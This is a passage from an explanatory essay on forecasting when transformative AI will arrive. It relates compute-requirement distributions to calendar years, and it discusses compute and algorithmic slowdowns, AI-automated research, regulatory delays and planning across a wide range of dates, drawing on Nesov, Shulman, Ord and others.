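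| Algorithmic gain per year | Grok 4's equivalent with 2020 algorithms | Carlsmith's credence in the crossed range | At most 10³⁵ FLOP, after failure | Next 4 OOMs, after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 10^26.9 FLOP | 16% | 58% | 26% |
| Threefold | 10^29.1 FLOP | 26% | 53% | 36% |
| Sixfold | 10^30.6 FLOP | 36% | 46% | 41% |

Faster algorithmic progress means that more of his distribution has already been ruled out, which lowers his confidence in reaching the threshold by 10³⁵ FLOP. It also raises the chance he should give to reaching it within the next 4 OOMs, from 17% to as much as 41%, because his distribution put more credence per OOM beyond +6 than before it.

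Whether the crossed range failed depends on the threshold being forecast. One could argue that the best systems of 2026 are already the capable, planning AI that Carlsmith was forecasting, even though nothing on the scale of the industrial revolution has happened. If so, his 25% turned out well, and he should not move any of it to larger requirements. A forecaster of transformative AI would still have to account for the range's failure to produce it.

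The conclusion also depends on how long people need to turn sufficient compute into a working system. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* gives researchers five years to experiment with their new computers. Nobody had spent five years with the equivalent of 10²⁹ FLOP by the time of Grok 4, and Carlsmith had taken 5 points off his 2030 forecast partly for this kind of delay. If 10²⁹ FLOP were enough in principle, there might still have been only an even chance of seeing a system that met his threshold by now. In that case, its absence should lower his credence in 10²⁹ FLOP being enough from 25% to 14%, not to zero, and his credence in 10³⁵ FLOP from 65% to 60%. If the chance of seeing it by now was only one in five, the two figures would be 21% and 63%, and he would have little reason to change his mind yet.

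## From orders of magnitude to calendar years

To turn a requirement distribution into dates, a forecaster also needs to know how fast developers move along the compute axis. If the largest training run in year t is x(t) effective OOMs above today's, the probability that enough compute is available by then is F(x(t)), which grows each year by about

f(x) × (OOMs crossed per year),

where f(x) is the credence per OOM. For the chance in the coming year, given that nothing has worked so far, the hazard replaces f(x):

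probability per year ≈ hazard per OOM × OOMs crossed per year.

The approximation is good when the result is small. For example, a hazard of 5% per OOM and growth of 1.2 OOMs a year give 6% a year.

Suppose again that the forecaster spreads their credence evenly over 20 OOMs, with 5% on each. Suppose also that effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, Redwood Research's estimate of the present pace, for four years, and then by 0.3 OOMs a year for sixteen years. Each period covers 4.8 OOMs and therefore gets 24% of the credence, although the second lasts four times as long.

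| Year | OOMs crossed by its end | Cumulative probability | Credence in that year | Chance in that year, given failure before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 6% | 6 points | 6% |
| 4 | 4.8 | 24% | 6 points | 7.3% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 25.5% | 1.5 points | 2.0% |
| 20 | 9.6 | 48% | 1.5 points | 2.8% |

Between years 4 and 5 the annual chance falls by almost three quarters, though the forecaster has learned nothing new about the requirement. The chance then rises slowly, because the hazard of a flat distribution increases with each failure.

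A slowdown also makes the forecast lopsided. The distribution over OOMs is symmetric, with its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles at +2, +10 and +18. At a steady 1.2 OOMs a year, developers would reach those points after 1.7, 8.3 and 15 years. With the slowdown, they would still reach the first after 1.7 years, but the other two would take 21 and 48 years. Whether and how much growth slows therefore matters a great deal for anyone whose median lies beyond the fast period.

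### How long training runs can keep growing

Redwood Research's 1.2 OOMs a year consists of about 0.7 from fivefold growth in physical compute and 0.5 from threefold gains in algorithms. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, estimates the growth in physical compute from the number and speed of chips in training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. The leading systems of 2024 had about 100,000 faster chips, and he expected a site in Abilene to have 400,000 to 500,000 even faster ones in 2026, enough for a training run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. On these figures, total system speed rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold (0.55 OOMs) a year.

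Most of that growth comes from spending. A dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year, so the cost of a leading system has to rise by a factor of 2.35 a year to supply the rest. The 2024 systems cost $4 billion to $5 billion, and the Abilene system would cost $22 billion to $28 billion. At the same rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the $140 billion system was borderline plausible, and the $770 billion system possible only if AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

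A $140 billion system could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 2 OOMs above Grok 4. If spending then stopped rising, compute would grow only through the 1.4-fold yearly improvement in price, or 0.15 OOMs a year. Training systems would have grown 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Readers of the post disputed the 1.4 figure. One expected chip production to keep growing about 1.3-fold a year and the chips to improve 1.2-fold, which gives 1.56-fold, or 0.19 OOMs, a year. This reader also expected chip designers' profit margins to shrink once demand stopped growing faster than supply. Nesov answered that even if this cut the cost of a system by 60%, it would save fewer than three of the 22 years. That seems right, since a one-time cut of that size adds only 0.4 OOMs. Another reader expected the supply of chip factories to become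 a constraint around 2028 even if funding was available.

Text may run short at about the same time. Many large models now use a design called mixture of experts, in which each word passes through only a small part of the network. This saves compute, but training such a model efficiently takes roughly three to six times as much text for each parameter in use. Nesov estimated that a very sparse model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens. Two developers had recently disclosed training sets of 36 trillion and 40 trillion. Repeating a text five times is nearly as good as having five times the text, and up to fifteen repetitions still help somewhat, so 100 trillion tokens repeated fourteen times might just be enough. Beyond that, an extra OOM of physical compute would probably add less than an OOM of effective compute, at least for learning from text.

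Nesov later revised some of this upwards. He had expected that staying on trend in 2028 and 2029 would take single training systems drawing 5 gigawatts, and nobody seemed to be building one. But the chips due in those years will do two to four times as much work per gigawatt as he had assumed, because their designers have committed to less precise arithmetic. A 2-gigawatt system would therefore be enough. He also came to think AI companies might plausibly earn a trillion dollars a year by 2030 to 2032. That would pay for systems of 30 to 50 gigawatts, though the supply chains would probably need until the mid-2030s to deliver one. He now expects the slowdown to begin gradually after 2029 and become severe only after 2035.

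### Whether algorithms slow down with compute

If spending levels off but algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute still grows by about 0.6 OOMs a year. The second 4.8 OOMs in the example would then take under eight years instead of sixteen. Growth would slow fourfold only if algorithmic progress slowed as well.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason to expect this. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. If compute for experiments grows more slowly, so do the improvements. Their model measures capability by the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in the time a person would need, that an AI completes half the time. Let Y be the horizon, C the training compute, E the compute for experiments, and A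 the multiplier from better algorithms. The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C),

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here F is simply some function from effective compute to horizons, not the cumulative probability. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A grows, and λ how much extra experiments help. After a while A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total compute, then

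growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute,

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model can happen only if γ is constant. If so, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. The models in each family differ in size but share their training methods. On logarithmic axes, horizon rose with compute in roughly straight lines of similar slope over about 4 OOMs. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95% after they corrected for how well each model's amount of training data suited its size. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers don't consider the test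 decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which stay close to the past trend until about 2028 and then fall below it. AI would reach a horizon of one month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as simple extrapolation gives. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for this harder target because more of the progress needed to reach it falls in the slow period, which is also why the forecast in the 20-OOM example is lopsided. All these dates extend a trend in which horizons doubled every seven months, and a faster trend would make them earlier.

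Applied to effective compute, the model implies that when physical growth falls from 0.7 to 0.15 OOMs a year, algorithmic growth falls in the same proportion, from 0.5 to 0.1. The total is then about 0.25, close to the example's 0.3. But the change isn't immediate. One of Nesov's readers guessed that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, because companies would learn to use what they had. If so, a compute slowdown in 2029 wouldn't become obvious in AI progress until around 2031 or 2032.

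### A shift of resources that can happen only once

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on AI, said in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that training budgets had recently been doubling about every six months, which contributes 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. He thought companies could keep this up for a while by taking chip production away from other uses and attracting physicists and programmers from other fields. He also thought a training run costing $100 billion was feasible with existing chip factories, but that a trillion-dollar run would need new ones.

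Once AI has absorbed the resources that can readily move into it, further growth has to come from growth in the economy and population. Shulman called the present redirection of resources "a one-time thing." Spending that grows only as fast as an economy expanding at 2% a year takes 116 years to rise tenfold. He therefore put a large share of his credence on about ten years and relatively little on the rest of the century.

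This argument needs a distribution over the compute required, and Shulman's was close to flat per OOM. In the 2000s he would have spread his credence over amounts like 10²⁵, 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations. At the low end, he found it hard to believe that the earliest AI researchers could have built a general intelligence with only as much computation as a fruit fly performs in a minute. His upper limit was the compute needed to repeat evolution by brute force, minus some simple savings, such as not repeating the same fatal mutation a billion times. The compute used by the largest AI systems had grown by more than 20 OOMs since 1952, a little over half of them before 2010 and the rest in the thirteen years after. He expected the scale-up to cover roughly half of the remaining OOMs over the next decade or so. A flat distribution then puts roughly half the credence on the OOMs covered in that period,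 provided that AI will be built at all.

Nesov's figures allow a rough check of that half. GPT-4's training compute is 15.7 OOMs below the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP. If training runs reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and then grow 1.4-fold a year, they will use 4.1 OOMs more compute than GPT-4 by 2033. Threefold algorithmic gains a year from 2023 add 4.8 OOMs, or 3.0 if they slow by three quarters after 2028. The scale-up would cover between 45% and 57% of the distance, and Shulman's savings on evolution would raise that share. With the slower algorithmic gains, each decade after 2033 would get about 17 percentage points.

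The calculation depends heavily on the flat distribution. A forecaster with a bell curve centred near the middle of the range could accept all the same growth figures and still think transformative AI unlikely in the first few years of the scale-up. Shulman also cited the rapid recent advances of language models as evidence that the scale-up would be enough.

In a 2025 online discussion, one commenter applied similar reasoning to the case where language models turn out to be a dead end. Another participant had written that nobody would then have reason to expect anything better within five or ten years. The commenter replied that about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the computation of a human lifetime, now cost $200,000 and would cost around $30,000 in five years, so researchers with quite different ideas could soon afford many experiments at that scale and much larger final runs. The commenter put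 about 20% on AGI within a decade even if current progress stalls.

The other participant asked why anyone should look near one lifetime rather than closer to evolution on a log scale, since evolution had far more data than any individual. The commenter agreed that both deserve weight but gave evolution less because it seems so wasteful, and the two ended up fairly close. Cotra's adjusted median for the lifetime anchor was higher, at 10²⁸ FLOP, but at the commenter's prices such a run would cost about $7 billion today and $1 billion in five years, so companies can afford it too.

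This source of probability would remain after the boom in spending ends. The price of a given experiment keeps falling by a factor of around 1.4 a year whether or not anybody builds a larger data centre, and the number of groups that can afford it keeps growing. A model based only on the largest training run leaves this out.

### One forecast, counted per order of magnitude and per year

In 2025, Nesov gave a complete forecast for AGI in terms of both compute and dates. He expected about 2 more OOMs of rapid scaling, ending around 2030, and gave a 30% chance that this would be enough for AGI. Of that 30%, he assigned 10 percentage points to the first OOM, for models that would appear by 2027. He assigned another 50% to the 3 OOMs he expected between 2030 and 2045, and the last 20% to later dates, partly because governments might agree on a lasting pause.

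| Period | OOMs of physical compute | Credence | Per OOM | Per year | Annual chance, given failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2030 | 2 | 30% | 15 points | 6 points | 7% |
| 2030–2045 | 3 | 50% | 17 points | 3 points | 8% |

Nesov gives the two periods nearly equal probability per OOM of compute. The first gets almost twice as much per year because compute grows half as fast in the second. Most of the yearly difference therefore comes from the pace of growth, rather than from any special reason to expect success before 2030.

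More surprisingly, the annual chance in the last column does not fall after 2030. By then the forecaster has used up 30% of the credence and must spread the rest over only a few OOMs, so the average hazard per OOM roughly doubles, from about 16% to 34%, just as growth halves from 0.4 to 0.2 OOMs a year. In the 20-OOM example, the annual chance dropped sharply because growth slowed by a factor of four and a wide range remained. So a slowdown always moves credence to later years, but it lowers the annual chance only if the hazard per OOM does not rise fast enough to compensate.

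A forecaster who ignored compute and assumed an 8% chance every year from 2025 would get almost the same dates as Nesov. The cumulative probabilities would be 34% by 2030, 53% by 2034 and 81% by 2045, compared with Nesov's 30%, 50% and 80%. Unlike that forecaster, Nesov would change his forecast if compute grew faster or slower than he expected.

The forecast has a second source of hazard that depends on elapsed time rather than compute. Spreading the 50% evenly over 2030 to 2045 would put the median in 2036, but Nesov put it at about 2034. He expected developers to spend the early 2030s getting more out of the compute they already had. If that work still failed after several years, he would begin to doubt that the existing compute was enough.

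In a later update, Nesov said that his timelines had not changed much overall, though his median was now 2032 or 2033. He gave 10% to the period up to 2027 and about 10% a year from then until 2032, with notably lower figures afterwards. The yearly 10% must be conditional on AGI not having arrived earlier, because six such steps give a total of 47%, which fits his median, whereas adding 10 points each time would give 60%. He made the update partly because of reinforcement learning, which in 2025 he had suspected mostly brought out abilities a model already had from pretraining. By the time of the update, it had brought even fairly small models to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he thought it could probably teach the deep skills that AGI needs.

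Nesov counts OOMs, but a forecaster might count major new abilities instead. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an interview with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, includes a rough estimate that a major new ability, such as sophisticated language or abstract reasoning, has arrived once every three years, or once every 3 OOMs of compute. These rates are the same while compute grows by one OOM a year, but they differ by a factor of more than three once growth slows to 0.3 OOMs a year. If transformative AI needs three more such abilities and each takes 3 OOMs, the last arrives after 18 years on the growth path in the 20-OOM example. If each takes three years regardless of compute, the last arrives after nine years.

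### AI that speeds up its own research

All the slowdowns so far assume that people do the research. If AI systems took over AI research, they could gain OOMs of effective compute through better software without waiting for new chips. Redwood Research estimates a median gain of about 6 effective OOMs in the first year after full automation, five times the present pace. Full automation here means that a company could remove all but five or ten of its human researchers and lose less than 5% of its speed. Redwood estimates that the company could then run 20,000 AI copies, each working at 50 times human speed, which is equivalent to a million top human researchers.

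In the 20-OOM example, 6 OOMs hold 30% of the credence. If full automation came at the start of the fifth year, the cumulative probability at the end of that year would be 54%, not 25.5%. A forecaster who gave automation at that time a 20% chance would take a weighted average of the two and get about 31%. Automation and the requirement are also related, which this calculation ignores. A system that can do all the work of an AI company is probably already close to transformative, so learning that one exists should also move the requirement distribution towards today's level.

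Shulman explained why such a loop could accelerate. A better chip design improves only the chips that factories make afterwards, while better software immediately improves every chip already running. Each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run. The next doubling is harder to find, but he guessed that it takes only 25% to 35% more effort. With twice the researchers and 30% more work, it takes 65% as long. If the first doubling takes four months, then twenty doublings, which make 6 OOMs, take

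4 × (1 + 0.65 + 0.65² + … + 0.65¹⁹) ≈ 11.4 months.

This is close to Redwood Research's figure, though the two estimates may not be independent. It assumes that AI does all the research, that labour is the only constraint, and that software has 6 OOMs of improvement left. Shulman himself expected the gains to run out at some point.

Whitfill and colleagues explicitly make the opposite assumption about labour. In their model, progress depends on compute for experiments, and adding human or AI researchers makes no difference. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year while compute grew fivefold, so if compute is the input, each doubling of it has produced about 0.7 doublings of efficiency. Shulman pointed out that the number of researchers doubles only every several years. If labour is the input instead, and it doubles every three years while efficiency doubles every eight months, each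 doubling of labour has produced 4.5 doublings of efficiency. The loop accelerates by itself only if each doubling of AI labour produces more than one further doubling. So forecasters should expect acceleration if they think labour drove most past progress, but not if they think compute did. It is hard to tell from past growth which is right, because labour and compute rose together.

In the interview, Patel raised the related doubt that if a handful of exceptional people make most of the important discoveries, automating everyone else's work may achieve little. Shulman agreed there was truth in this. The stronger this kind of bottleneck is, the less partial automation would help before AI could do nearly the whole job. Shulman also thought that AI could contribute in ways no person would, for example by writing a billion practice problems for its successors.

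Recent arguments are about whether current methods can supply the difficult part. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, told Robert Wiblin that the answer depends largely on whether progress mostly needs hill climbing (many small improvements that researchers can measure) or rare creative ideas such as connectionism. He thought current models might manage hill climbing but had not yet shown they could produce such ideas. He also suspected that mistakes in models' answers may be getting harder to spot without the answers becoming more accurate, which would make the models look more capable than they are.

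*Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* argues that current methods allow unlimited progress only on tasks whose results are easy to check. Ruthenis finds it plausible that these methods will produce fairly general researchers and engineers, but not that these would work much faster than humanity does. Much AI research produces a score that a computer can check, so his argument leaves room for a considerable speed-up in that research.

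In his update, Nesov also considered the automation of routine AI research. He saw it as a way AGI might arrive in 2026 or 2027 if it came that early, but he did not raise his probability for those years. He also took language models' solutions to some open technical problems as evidence of real skill. Measuring the loop directly would instead require tracking how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is falling, and whether that rate rises even when a company's own compute and staff do not grow. If the rate rose from 0.5 to 1 OOM a year, the algorithmic part of growth would double and, in the 20-OOM example, each year would gain 2.5 points of credence.

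### Delays that more compute would not shorten

A sufficient training run would take time to have transformative effects, because developers may need years to turn the compute into a working system and other people need time to adopt it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* treats regulation as a very strong argument for a long gap between AGI and its widespread use. Regulation accounts for much of the author's probability of a gap longer than three years, and almost all of the probability of one longer than ten. Still, regulation has delayed even Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years, and some kinds of work need no government approval. The author also gives a reason to expect a short gap. Companies adopt computers slowly because they have to hire specialists to install and secure them, and an AGI could do that work itself.

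A delay of d years replaces x(t) with x(t − d), which shifts the whole curve to the right. Its effect on the probability depends on how fast compute was growing d years earlier. In the 20-OOM example, a three-year delay cuts the probability by the end of year 4 from 24% to 6%. By the end of year 7, it cuts the probability only from 28.5% to 24%, and the difference is still 4.5 points at year 20. A delay of a few years is therefore very important for questions about this decade but almost irrelevant for questions about the middle of the century. The year 4 figure should strictly be a little above 6%, because with a three-year delay the training runs of the last three years have not yet had time to fail.

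A pause, by contrast, stops x(t) from growing while it lasts, and an indefinite pause could keep the cumulative probability permanently below what the requirement distribution alone would imply. Nesov thinks a lasting ban becomes more likely if AGI has not arrived by 2035 to 2045, since attitudes around the world may have changed by then. Delays and pauses also interact with the software loop. A company waiting for approval to sell a system can still use it for its own research, so a rule that slows adoption does not necessarily slow the growth of effective compute.

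### Planning over a wide range of dates

Because so many steps are uncertain, a forecast in years should be wide, even for someone fairly sure about compute. *Broad Timelines* (Ord 2026) also argues for wide forecasts, because well-informed experts have long disagreed about dates and no individual is in a position to be confident that the others are wrong. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI as a system that could take over the world if its goals were bad, and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress.

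Even forecasters known for predicting early dates have broad distributions. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to become at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, but he gives only a 27% chance that this will have happened by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. His distribution has the same lopsided shape as the flat distribution in the 20-OOM example after a slowdown was included. Ord argues that summarizing such a forecast as a single year misleads almost everyone who hears it, since most people take it to mean that year or one close to it.

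Ord argues that people who want the arrival of transformative AI to go well can't pick a convenient date just because the evidence allows it. They also can't wait for the uncertainty to go away, because it probably won't until the events are happening. They should hedge against an early arrival, when the world will be least prepared, but also start projects that take five or ten years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so writing a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If transformative AI arrives in 2035 or later, the world will also have changed, perhaps with other leading companies and high unemployment, and plans that fit today's politics too closely may be useless.

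One commenter agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought that most people should still concentrate on early dates, because fewer people have prepared for them, the risks are higher, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. The commenter also gave higher probabilities than Ord did, putting 25% on AI research being fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five. On those figures, Ord's hypothetical book keeps only about half its value, but it is still worth writing if the author's next-best option is worth less than half of the book's full value. Ord accepts that work on early dates has special advantages. He guesses that somebody whose best project takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

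The claim that early cases offer more leverage is disputed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates how probable each date is from how much good a given effort would do if that date were correct. It grants that an early arrival is more neglected and carries a higher risk of AI takeover. But the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, adds that later dates also have major advantages, and that people have neglected the expected value of the future in each case. If a later arrival tends to lead to a better future, preventing a disaster in that case preserves more value.

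The commenter also expected work aimed at early dates to be useful if AI comes late, and to do little harm. Another reader doubted that it would do little harm, because AI companies justify racing ahead by saying that powerful AI is coming soon and that responsible developers had better build it first. A third thought that the usual portfolio has too little work on gaining time, whichever dates are correct. Many people study how to make AI safe and few work on gaining time, although research could not solve several of the safety problems if AI arrived early.

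A reader also criticized Ord's definition, pointing out that people may argue for years about whether an AI could take over the world, just as they already argue about whether AGI exists. Ord replied that with a measurable threshold, such as the replacement of 99% of remote jobs, planners would have to work out how its date relates to the one they care about. They would also have to estimate how hard the last 1% of those jobs is to automate, which could determine the forecast date but have almost nothing to do with the danger.
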